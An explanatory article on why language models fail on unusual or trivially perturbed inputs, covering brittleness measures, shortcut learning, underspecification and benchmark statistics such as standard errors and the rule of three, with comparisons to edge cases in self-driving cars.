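# Why language models fail on edge cases, and how self-driving cars compare

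## What counts as an edge case, and what does it mean for a model to be brittle?

Engineers call a situation an edge case when it is at the margin of what a system normally handles. They call a system brittle when it does well on ordinary inputs but fails after a trivial change to one, or on an easy but unusual one. Machine-learning programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. No collection of examples contains every input the program will later receive, so every such program has edge cases.

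Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. A driverless car steers, brakes and navigates traffic with nobody at the wheel, whereas the much more common cars with driver assistance need a person ready to take over. People compare the two because both rest on the same principles of learning from data, as a former expert at the US highway safety agency argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. The comparison is also useful because good average performance is enough for many uses of text, while a car must also handle rare, difficult situations correctly.

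### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between these units, which are called weights. Developers first gather an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filter it. The model is then given a passage with the next word missing, such as "The capital of Spain is", and outputs a probability for each word that might follow. If "Madrid" gets a low probability, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make "Madrid" more likely next time. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. This stage is called pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, it takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples.

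Pre-training produces a program that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In post-training, developers give the model examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that turn out to be correct. Some models, called reasoning models, also learn to work through intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing power on each question. Developers don't need to write a rule such as "if the question contains *not*, rule out the usual answer" at any stage, and the model learns whatever it does with the word "not" from examples.

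A model's training data is all the material it is trained on. The distribution of that data is what it contains and how often each thing occurs. An input unlike anything in the data is out of distribution.

Researchers measure how good a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right, so a model that gets 900 items right out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 90%. Golsefid (2026) complains in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* that this one number dominates how people judge language models. The number can also stand for either accuracy on the benchmark's own items or accuracy on all potential items similar to them, which NIST, the US standards agency, treats as separate quantities. Somebody choosing a model usually wants to know the second, but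 even that doesn't cover items unlike those in the benchmark.

Researchers tend to draw test items from the same source as training items because a random split makes the held-out part a fair sample of the whole set. The model's score on that part is then a sound estimate of how it will do on more examples of the same kind. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, for instance, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of questions and kept half of them for the final test, with most of the rest for training. But any kind of example missing from the whole set is also missing from the test.

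General-purpose language models complicate this because nobody divides the internet into training and test sets. Benchmark writers take their questions from exams, websites and textbooks, and the training data contains the same kinds of text. Sometimes the overlap is total. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a programming benchmark with items from a popular tutorial site, where the top models are those whose training data included that site. The benchmark would measure memory, even though its scores would be perfectly repeatable.

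### Two forms of brittleness

One form of brittleness is sensitivity to changes that should not matter. A model may answer a question correctly, then get it wrong when someone adds a typo or an extra space, or changes the layout of the answer options. Researchers call such a deliberate change a perturbation. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) allows a perturbation only if it keeps the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it.

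Their definition of brittleness has the merit of separating it from plain difficulty. Take two questions, each in ten wordings. One model is right on all ten wordings of question 1 and wrong on all ten of question 2. Another model is right on five wordings of each. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first model simply finds question 2 hard, while the second flips back and forth on questions it can evidently answer. Romanou and colleagues capture this by splitting the total variance of the right and wrong answers in two:

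total variance = variance between items + variance within items across wordings

Brittleness is the within-item share of the total. It is 0 for the first model here and 1 for the second. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so their figure includes any randomness in a model's output, and they treat it as an upper bound.

Whether a change to a prompt should affect the answer is sometimes a judgement call. Typos clearly should not, but Golsefid's tests also include arithmetic problems with an added instruction that contradicts the task, where the original answer is still scored as correct. A model that follows the added instruction fails the test, but it is less clear that the model has misunderstood the user.

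The other form of brittleness is failure on an input that is easy but unusual. The model may give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes famous puzzles that were edited as little as possible to make their solutions trivial. In one of the original puzzles, a series of people open and close 100 lockers according to a pattern, and the well-known answer is that ten lockers end up open. Google's Gemini answered 10 to the original and, wrongly, to the trivial version as well. The editors were told to try again if large models did not fall for an edit, so these puzzles show that the failure exists but not how common it is.

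A brittle model changes its answer because of a typo, even though the right answer is still the same. The edit to the locker puzzle does change the right answer, but the model gives the old one. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the other. Training a model to ignore small changes in wording could even make it worse at noticing the ones that affect the right answer.

### Unusual does not mean difficult

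How difficult a question is and how unusual it is are separate properties. A question can be difficult but common, like an integral of a type that fills textbooks, or easy but very unusual, like a request for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Difficulty alone therefore does not determine which questions a model gets right, and a model that can do graduate mathematics can still fail a question for children. The neon sign example comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which uses the phrase "jagged frontier" for the uneven line between what models can and cannot do.

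In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separates the two properties. They started from 30 real riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. They then changed a few words in each riddle to remove the trick. In the altered version of this one, the cowboy leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday.

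The 100 adults in the study found the real riddles harder, getting 50.5% of them right, compared with 80.5% of the altered versions. Nine language models showed the opposite pattern, getting 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. The real riddles are all over the internet with their solutions, while hardly anyone had written down the altered ones before. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so the gap may be a different size in reasoning models. Even without it, one of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read most of the altered riddles literally.

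### Three senses of "edge case"

The riddles also show why the term "edge case" needs care. A cowboy with a horse called Friday is rare in life but common in the text that language models are trained on.

In everyday use, an edge case is something rare in the world. Jeremy Carlson, who leads research on autonomous driving at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew (2026) that edge cases are odd or unique examples that are unlikely to come up in regular driving. The British standards body BSI defines the term more narrowly in *Edge case* (2022), as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter in a scenario, such as a pedestrian who crosses at a sprint. It calls a combination of such values a "corner case".

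Programmers often use "edge case" to mean a value at an extreme or on a boundary. A program that averages a list of numbers may crash when the list is empty, and a form for people aged 18 and over may mishandle someone who is exactly 18. Testers can find many of these values in advance by reading the specification. Ordinary language has few such marked boundaries, so this sense of the term is the least useful for language models.

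In the third sense, an edge case is anything the training data contains too little of, or none of, regardless of how often it occurs on real streets. The safety engineer Phil Koopman recommends this definition for driverless cars in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). Koopman's examples include ice cream trucks in winter and the bright vests of road workers. The vests are an everyday sight, but they are still an edge case for a car whose training avoided construction zones.

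Koopman pictures the training data as a chart on which each example is a dot, with one cluster from dry days and another from wet days. A new situation inside a cluster should cause no trouble. Point A lies between the clusters and represents a road that is damp after rain but has no puddles. The system has no separate category for "damp", so it may treat the road as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. Point B lies far outside both clusters and could be ice or a flood, for which the system has no similar training examples. The usual remedy in both cases is to collect more data.

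More data helps less with events that belong to normal conditions but hardly ever happen, such as a patch of spilled oil on a dry road. These events make up the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and each happens once in a million trips. A designer could safely ignore any one of them, but about one trip in a hundred would include some odd event.

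Koopman writes that, unless the equipment is faulty, any mistake by a driverless car means by definition that the car had met an edge case. One of the objections Koopman expects is serious. If every such mistake counts, then saying "it was an edge case" only repeats that there was a mistake and doesn't explain it. Supporting a claim that something was scarce in the training data requires looking at the data. Outsiders can rarely do this for the leading language models, because developers publish little about how they build them, so claims of scarcity are usually guesses based on how a model behaves.

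### Ordinary things in a new combination

The hardest edge cases may contain nothing that is rare on its own. BSI's corner case combines rare values, but Koopman points to new combinations of ordinary things, which neither of BSI's terms covers.

Any decent set of training data for driving has plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but how a car should respond depends on how they are combined. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to the side that reads "slow". The two scenes look nearly the same, and a car that treats the worker's sign like a fixed one will drive off into the roadworks.

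The scenes differ in whether the pole is planted or hand-held. Other clues can help, though none is certain. The worker probably wears a bright vest. A construction zone may be in view, unless it is round the corner. A detailed map might show where the permanent signs are, if the car has one and it is up to date. Koopman adds variations: a school crossing guard who lets the stop paddle hang upside down at their side, or a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt, whom the car must recognise above all as a pedestrian.

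The simplest close parallel in language is negation. Every word in "What is not the capital of Spain?" is common, and a model will have seen the question without "not" in countless forms. The full question calls for an answer other than Madrid, but Yoon and colleagues found that models often give the familiar answer to such questions anyway. The eight models they tested repeated their answers to between 37% and 71% of the questions they had first answered correctly, even after a negation was added. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of these cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The wording is odd, and a person might take it for a slip of the tongue. Still, the model's task is easier than the car's in one respect, because the decisive word is always in the question, while a hazard on the road may be hidden around a corner.

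Koopman's chart does not capture this kind of case very well. By its wording, the question about Spain sits in the middle of a dense cluster, one small word away from sentences the model has learned well, and that closeness causes the error. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found the same problem in BERT, an early language model from Google that fills in blanks. It completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". They reasoned that if a model relies on the most similar sentence in its training data, and that sentence is affirmative, its completion of the negated sentence will generally be wrong.

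Whether negation is an edge case therefore depends on the sense of the term. "Not" is one of the most common words in English, but negation is scarce in many benchmarks, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), which is one reason the weakness may not show up in scores. Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are also scarce in training text. But when they trained a new copy of BERT on an artificial text with as many negated sentences as affirmative ones, it reproduced the sentences it had seen and still did badly on new ones of both kinds. It got the new ones right only after they trained it directly to tell true sentences from false ones.

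## Why does a high average score say so little about unusual inputs?

Negated questions are rare in many benchmarks, so they have little effect on the average score. The same arithmetic applies to rare inputs in a test of any system, including a driverless car.

Suppose one input in 500 is unusual. Model A gets 99% of ordinary inputs right but only 20% of unusual ones. Model B also gets 99% of ordinary inputs right, and it gets every unusual one right. Accuracy is the average of a model's two rates, weighted by how common each kind of input is:

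Model A: 0.998 × 99% + 0.002 × 20% = 98.84%

Model B: 0.998 × 99% + 0.002 × 100% = 99.00%

A scores 0.16 percentage points below B, although A fails four out of five unusual inputs and B fails none. Unusual inputs make up only 0.2% of the total, so even a model that failed all of them would score 0.2 points below B.

A gap this small disappears in the luck of the draw. A test of 1,000 items contains two unusual ones on average, and about one such test in seven contains none. The usual way to work out how far luck can shift a score, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends to AI researchers, is to treat the test items as a random sample from an endless supply of similar questions. If a model gets a share s of n items right, then

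standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the model's accuracy on the whole supply. For a score of 99% on 1,000 items, it is about 0.3 points. The range within two standard errors of the score should contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time, so a model that scores 99.0% could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 98.4% to 99.6%. Model A's accuracy is well inside that range. If the two models make their mistakes independently, A will outscore B on about a third of such tests.

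A longer test helps, but the gap between A and B reaches the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors only at about 32,000 items. Miller advises researchers to compare models question by question, which removes the luck that affects both, such as an unusually hard set of questions. If A and B miss exactly the same ordinary questions, about 2,400 items are then enough. A test of 100 unusual items would take far less work and still show the difference, because A would get about 20 right and B all 100, but the test writer has to know which kind of unusual input to write.

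Out of a million requests, each model fails about 10,000 ordinary ones, and A fails another 1,600. A's slightly lower average is therefore a fair measure for someone who minds every error equally. The average is misleading when errors on unusual inputs do more harm than others, or when the same few users keep sending such inputs.

### What a perfect score proves

The standard error formula breaks down for the highest scores. If a model answers 50 out of 50 questions correctly, s is 1 and the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that standard error bars are usually far too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

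For perfect scores, statisticians have a better tool, the rule of three. Let p be the rate at which a model fails. If the test items are independent, the chance of getting all n right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The rule looks for the highest failure rate at which a flawless run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

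When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A model that gets all 1,000 items of a benchmark right could therefore still fail 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million requests. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 inputs, it would have to answer 300,000 items without a mistake. The same arithmetic sets the number of miles needed to prove a car safe.

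Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that seeing no cases does not prove a drug harmless, and gives 3/n as the upper limit for trials with more than 30 people. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also works for subgroups of patients, such as one age group. The two unusual items in the 1,000-item test are a similar subgroup. Two items are too few for 3/n, but the full equation shows that a model that gets both right could still fail as many as 78% of unusual inputs, which is hardly better than Model A.

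The rule also depends on the items being independent, and often they aren't. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A perfect score on related questions is also weaker evidence than one on independent questions, because the effective n is smaller than the number of questions.

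More important for edge cases, p is the failure rate only for inputs from the same source as the test items. Suppose a benchmark consists of 1,000 questions from school exams that never use negation, but one in 50 user requests does. A model that fails every negated question and no others would get a perfect score. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.3%, which is correct for those exam questions, but the model would fail 2% of user requests.

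### Wrong answer keys and leaked items

When a model's score is nearly perfect, its few remaining errors are hard to interpret because some of them come from mistakes in the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses a point for a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in samples from 15 older benchmarks. For the text benchmarks, they gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer was marked wrong.

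A check of 300 items from GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, found 26 badly written questions and one wrong answer. One of the bad questions starts with ten stalls of cows and ends with twenty. The same check of 300 items from SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, found 27 badly written questions and three wrong answers. These counts are minimums because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the answer key.

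Vendrow and colleagues then removed the bad questions and corrected the wrong answers, and called the results "platinum benchmarks". On SVAMP, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so most of the apparent failures were caused by mistakes in the benchmark. The average fell from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K, but only from 16.6 to 15.0 on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, so nearly all of the errors on those puzzles were real.

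Without this kind of checking, it is easy to blame the benchmark for every error. Vendrow and colleagues describe a common pattern in which scores level off at 90% to 95%, and researchers attribute the remaining errors to faulty items and move on to a harder benchmark. Real failures then go unexamined. For example, several models were asked which of two events happened second and named the first. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of the same form, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small each got over 85% of them wrong. These 2024 models are long out of date, but they are real counterparts of Model A because they did well on most of the benchmarks and failed nearly all of one narrow, easy type of question.

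In another, stranger error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because a school can't hire a fraction of a bus. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

Cleaning has its own drawbacks. One of the cleaned benchmarks has only 100 questions, so by the rule of three a perfect score on it still allows a failure rate of 3%. Cleaning also removes odd wording. One benchmark included the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker had made by changing "is" to "isn't". Deleting it made sense because nobody can mark an answer to it fairly. But real users also write confused questions, and a benchmark without any can't show how a model handles them.

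Leaked items raise scores. An item has leaked if it was in the model's training data, as with the programming benchmark taken from a popular tutorial site. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items have leaked and the model has memorized all 200 answers. If it gets 90% of the other 800 right, it scores 92%, but it will get only 90% on new questions.

Leaks also undermine the rule of three, because a remembered answer is no evidence about new inputs. If a model gets all 1,000 items right but 700 of them had leaked, n is only 300 and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 1%. If the two unusual items are among the leaked ones, Model A can answer both from memory, and its results on them will look the same as Model B's. If the answer key contains errors, a model that has memorised it can even outscore one that works out the right answers.

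### Changes that cancel out

An average can also stay the same while many of the individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, then answers them again with some irrelevant text in front of each one. The figures in this table are invented:

| Result without the text, then with it | Questions | Right without the text | Right with the text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right, then right | 870 | 870 | 870 |
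| Right, then wrong | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 898 |

Accuracy falls only slightly, from 90.0% to 89.8%, even though 58 answers changed. Of these, 30 went from right to wrong and 28 from wrong to right, and the average reflects only the difference between those two numbers.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern in eight models. Their irrelevant text was about 21,000 characters of made-up words, each three to eight random letters long. They placed it before each question, using up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (questions with short factual answers).

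A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without gibberish and 20 times with it, using ten different gibberish texts. They turned extended reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level if it couldn't be turned off.

Instead of counting flipped answers, they measured how far the success rate on each question moved. If a model is right in 18 of 20 attempts without the gibberish and in 12 of 20 with it, the change for that question is −30 points. Two different averages of these changes are then possible:

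change in accuracy = average of the changes, with their plus and minus signs

instability = average of the sizes of the changes, ignoring the signs

In the first average, gains and losses cancel. In the second they add up. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the average drop among the tenth of questions that suffered most. From this figure and from the instability, they subtracted an estimate of what chance variation between attempts would produce. These are the results on MMLU-Pro:

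| Model | Accuracy without gibberish (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Drop in the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
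| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. Its accuracy did not change, yet its success rate fell by almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Average accuracy did change in other cases, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 points on SimpleQA and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 on GPQA. Among the models with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and its instability was at most 4.9. The instability of gpt-oss-120b, which ran at a low reasoning setting, never exceeded 3.6.

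The fragile questions differ from model to model, so developers can't simply collect them. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the changes in one model's success rates and those in another's averaged 0.00. Success rates were no more likely to change on questions that judges found ambiguous than on others. They tended to change more on questions where the model was already unsure, but that uncertainty didn't predict whether the gibberish would help or hurt.

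Few users paste pages of gibberish into a chatbot, so Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 with random web pages and with earlier, unrelated questions and answers, which caused instability too. Letting models reason reduced the instability a lot. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the drop in the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. The table therefore probably overstates the problem for people who use the strongest models with reasoning on, though models still did much worse on some questions.

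Higher accuracy did not always bring more stability. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% on the older MMLU benchmark after pre-training alone and 78.5% after post-training, but the drop in the worst tenth grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

### How many answers flip on a plain rerun?

Some answers change even when the input stays the same, because chatbots normally choose each word partly at random. If a model gets a question right with probability s, the chance that one of two attempts is right and the other wrong is 2s(1 − s). That chance is 50% when s is 50%, 9.5% when s is 95%, and about 2% when s is 99%.

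This variation accounts for a good part of the instability Zhang and colleagues first measured. GPT-5.5's instability on MMLU-Pro was 4.6 points, of which they attributed 2.2 to chance. For Mistral Large 3, chance explained only 1.8 of 10.2 points. They also split the attempts into two halves. For every model, the questions on which it did better or worse in one half tended to show the same change in the other. The correlations on MMLU-Pro were between 0.60 and 0.87, which chance alone would not produce.

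Turning off the random choice of words doesn't stop all the flips, because the software that runs the models can still give slightly different results each time. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, ran 902 GSM8K questions twice in this mode with identical settings. Between 0.9% and 2.4% of the answers flipped, depending on the model. When they included reworded versions of the questions, the flips went about equally in both directions and accuracy did not shift consistently, much as in the invented table above.

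Repeating a test more times reveals more inconsistent results. *HEPToolBench 1.2 (2026)*, a test of how well language models operate particle physics software, includes five identical runs of 28 tasks on each of ten models. In 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, the five runs included both passes and failures, while the average scores barely changed. Small models can be much less consistent. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs (2025)* covers 26 small and medium-sized models, and the small ones answered only about 50% to 80% of multiple-choice questions consistently.

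The number of answers that flip after a change to the questions means little without the number that flip on an unchanged rerun. If 3% of answers flip after someone adds a typo to each question, and 2% flip with no changes, the typos may explain only a small part of the 3%.

Researchers can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes the noise across repeated attempts from the noise due to the choice of questions. In question-by-question comparisons of two models, the noise across repeated attempts was usually larger. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, a simple comparison of two models' scores can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated attempts lowers this to 2 to 4 points. However,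 averaging doesn't change which questions are on the test, so a 1,000-item test with two unusual items still has only two after 50 runs.

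## Why do models trained on text go wrong on unusual inputs that people find easy?

Unusual inputs are rare in both training data and most tests, so training does little to make a model handle them correctly. Suppose two rules give the same right answer to every typical input, but the developers want only one of them. Training changes the model's weights to make right answers more likely, so the typical examples don't determine which rule it learns. A model that learns the wrong rule will still score high on a test drawn from the same source. Only an unusual input on which the rules disagree can show which one the model learned.

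Researchers call the unwanted rule a shortcut. It gives right answers on typical inputs for the wrong reason. A person who follows the correct rule finds the unusual input no harder than the rest, so the model's mistake looks silly.

### The word-overlap rule

The classic demonstration used models that are now several generations old. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied programs that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A reader works this out from the grammar, but a program could also get it right with a much cruder rule, answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the word-overlap rule still answers yes, which is wrong.

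The programs learned from MNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs. The word-overlap rule gave the right answer to 2,158 of these pairs and the wrong answer to 261. Even those 261 were weak evidence against the rule, because a program could get 133 of them right by learning a second shortcut about negation. In those 133 pairs, only the first sentence contained a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". That leaves at most 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 in MNLI, that neither shortcut explains.

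McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS, which deliberately includes cases where the shortcuts fail. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. One of these assumes that any unbroken run of words from the first sentence follows from that sentence, so a model using it would conclude from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. For each of the three rules, they used templates to make 5,000 sentence pairs where the rule gives the right answer and 5,000 where it gives the wrong one.

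They tested four programs, including BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test. All four were almost always right on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts work. On the other pairs, the programs mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got none of the pairs right when the only change was swapping subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

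The sentences were not too hard for people. Linguists got 97% right and online workers 76%. The workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes or no, so their mistakes did not follow the shortcuts. BERT also had the necessary grammar, since it did well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object.

The strongest evidence that the training data caused these failures comes from an experiment that changed the data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, none of them from the test itself, and retrained the same four programs. Most of the programs then did very well on HANS, and BERT's score on the ordinary test rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

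The extra pairs only partly fixed the problem, though. When they left out some sentence types, BERT handled a few of the missing types but scored 0% on passive sentences where the correct answer was yes. The extra pairs still included many passive sentences where the answer was no, so BERT had probably replaced one shortcut with another.

### Do current models still take shortcuts?

We can infer very little about the models of 2026 from the HANS scores. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) complains that researchers keep citing the failures of old systems as if they were limits of the technology. For instance, BERT did slightly worse than chance on a test of common sense about pronouns, while DeBERTa, a later model of nearly the same design, got 96%.

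In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the logic of HANS to ten recent models. They wrote 100 everyday scenarios, each offering a convenient option and a more cautious one. Each scenario has two versions, and an unstated fact makes the cautious option necessary in only one of them. In one pair, the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the problem. A model that always picks the cautious option would get every couch-type question right and every lamp-type question wrong.

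Claude Opus 4.6 picked the cautious option every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. The figures were 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4, and 96% and 10% for human raters. The raters' figures look somewhat better than they should, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which raters mostly agreed. Still, nine of the ten models were worse than the raters at telling the two versions apart. The models did far better than BERT did on HANS, because they usually responded to the fact that mattered. But a good score on the couch-type questions alone would have hidden their remaining errors.

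Li and colleagues also gave seven open models variations on a viral question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, to see how the models weigh the distance against the need to have the car there. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to drive. The need to have the car there shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, when it should have settled the question at every distance.

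In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models learned to calculate (a − b) × c by first writing down a − b. The arithmetic was modulo 38, so numbers start again from 0 when they reach 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are, and if c is 19, the answer can only be 0 or 19. Throughout training, the models relied less on the intermediate step when c was 0, 19 or another value that offered a similar shortcut.

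*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to prevent this. The method calculates how each training example would change the model's weights, then gives less influence to examples that mostly teach the final answer and whose changes don't help with held-out problems. Models trained this way reasoned more robustly on several tasks. Both results come from controlled training, so they are better evidence of a cause than any test of a finished chatbot, but neither involved a leading commercial model.

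### Equal scores, different behaviour

If the training data can't choose between two rules, something else has to. In simple cases it can be pure chance. Imagine a program that looks at two features of each input, u and v, and outputs

a × u + b × v

Training has to find the weights a and b. Suppose u and v are equal in every training example, and the correct output is that same number. Any weights with a + b = 1 then give a perfect score. Because u and v are equal, each step of ordinary training changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between a and b stays constant. A program that starts with a = 0.2 and b = 0 ends with 0.6 and 0.4, while one that starts with a = 0 and b = 0.8 ends with 0.1 and 0.9. The two trained programs give the same output whenever u equals v, so no test of that kind would show the difference between them. On an unusual input where u is 1 and v is 0, the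 first outputs 0.6 and the second 0.1.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind. They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut improves the score. One program for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks are useful evidence in that data, so every program trained on it should learn to use them. If the problem is underspecification, programs trained in the same way should instead fail in different ways.

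D'Amour and colleagues checked this by retraining programs for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. They changed only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the random parts of training, including the starting weights. The programs' ordinary scores stayed about the same, but they behaved differently on tests designed to stress them. This is direct evidence that chance in training can determine how a program handles unusual inputs. It also offers some hope, since a program that handles them better need not have a lower ordinary score.

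Running the same experiment on a leading language model would require repeating months of pre-training many times. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish disturbs different questions in different models, which is one hint that the problem persists. But those models also differ in data, size and design, so underspecification is a plausible explanation for the models of 2026 that nobody has demonstrated directly.

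### A preference for likely text

Shortcuts can arise in any kind of machine learning, but a more specific problem may come from training language models to predict the next word. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained this way should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One of their tasks was rot-13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. To decode a message, you shift each letter back, whether or not the message makes sense. The test used likely sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", odd ones such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and scrambled versions of the odd ones. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the likely sentences but only 13% of the least likely.

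They saw similar gaps when they varied the likelihood of the input or used a rarer version of a task:

| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy, likely or common | Accuracy, unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Decode rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Put a list of words in reverse order | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode into rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |

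Their explanation uses Bayes' rule, which in this case says that

P(answer given the question) is proportional to P(question given the answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as ordinary text. For a model that had mastered the cipher, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second would not matter. But suppose a model is slightly unsure, and the first factor is only 20 times larger for the right word than for a wrong one. If the wrong word is 100 times more likely in that sentence, it ends up 5 times more probable overall. GPT-4's mistakes often look like this. It decoded one odd sentence as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users", where the correct text had "Annathon" and "Copyright". McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models carry out this calculation,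 only that their behaviour should resemble its results.

Models also do worse on rare tasks because they have had less practice at them. Rot-13 is about 60 times more common online than rot-2, which shifts letters by two places and is no harder, and GPT-4 was much better at rot-13. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

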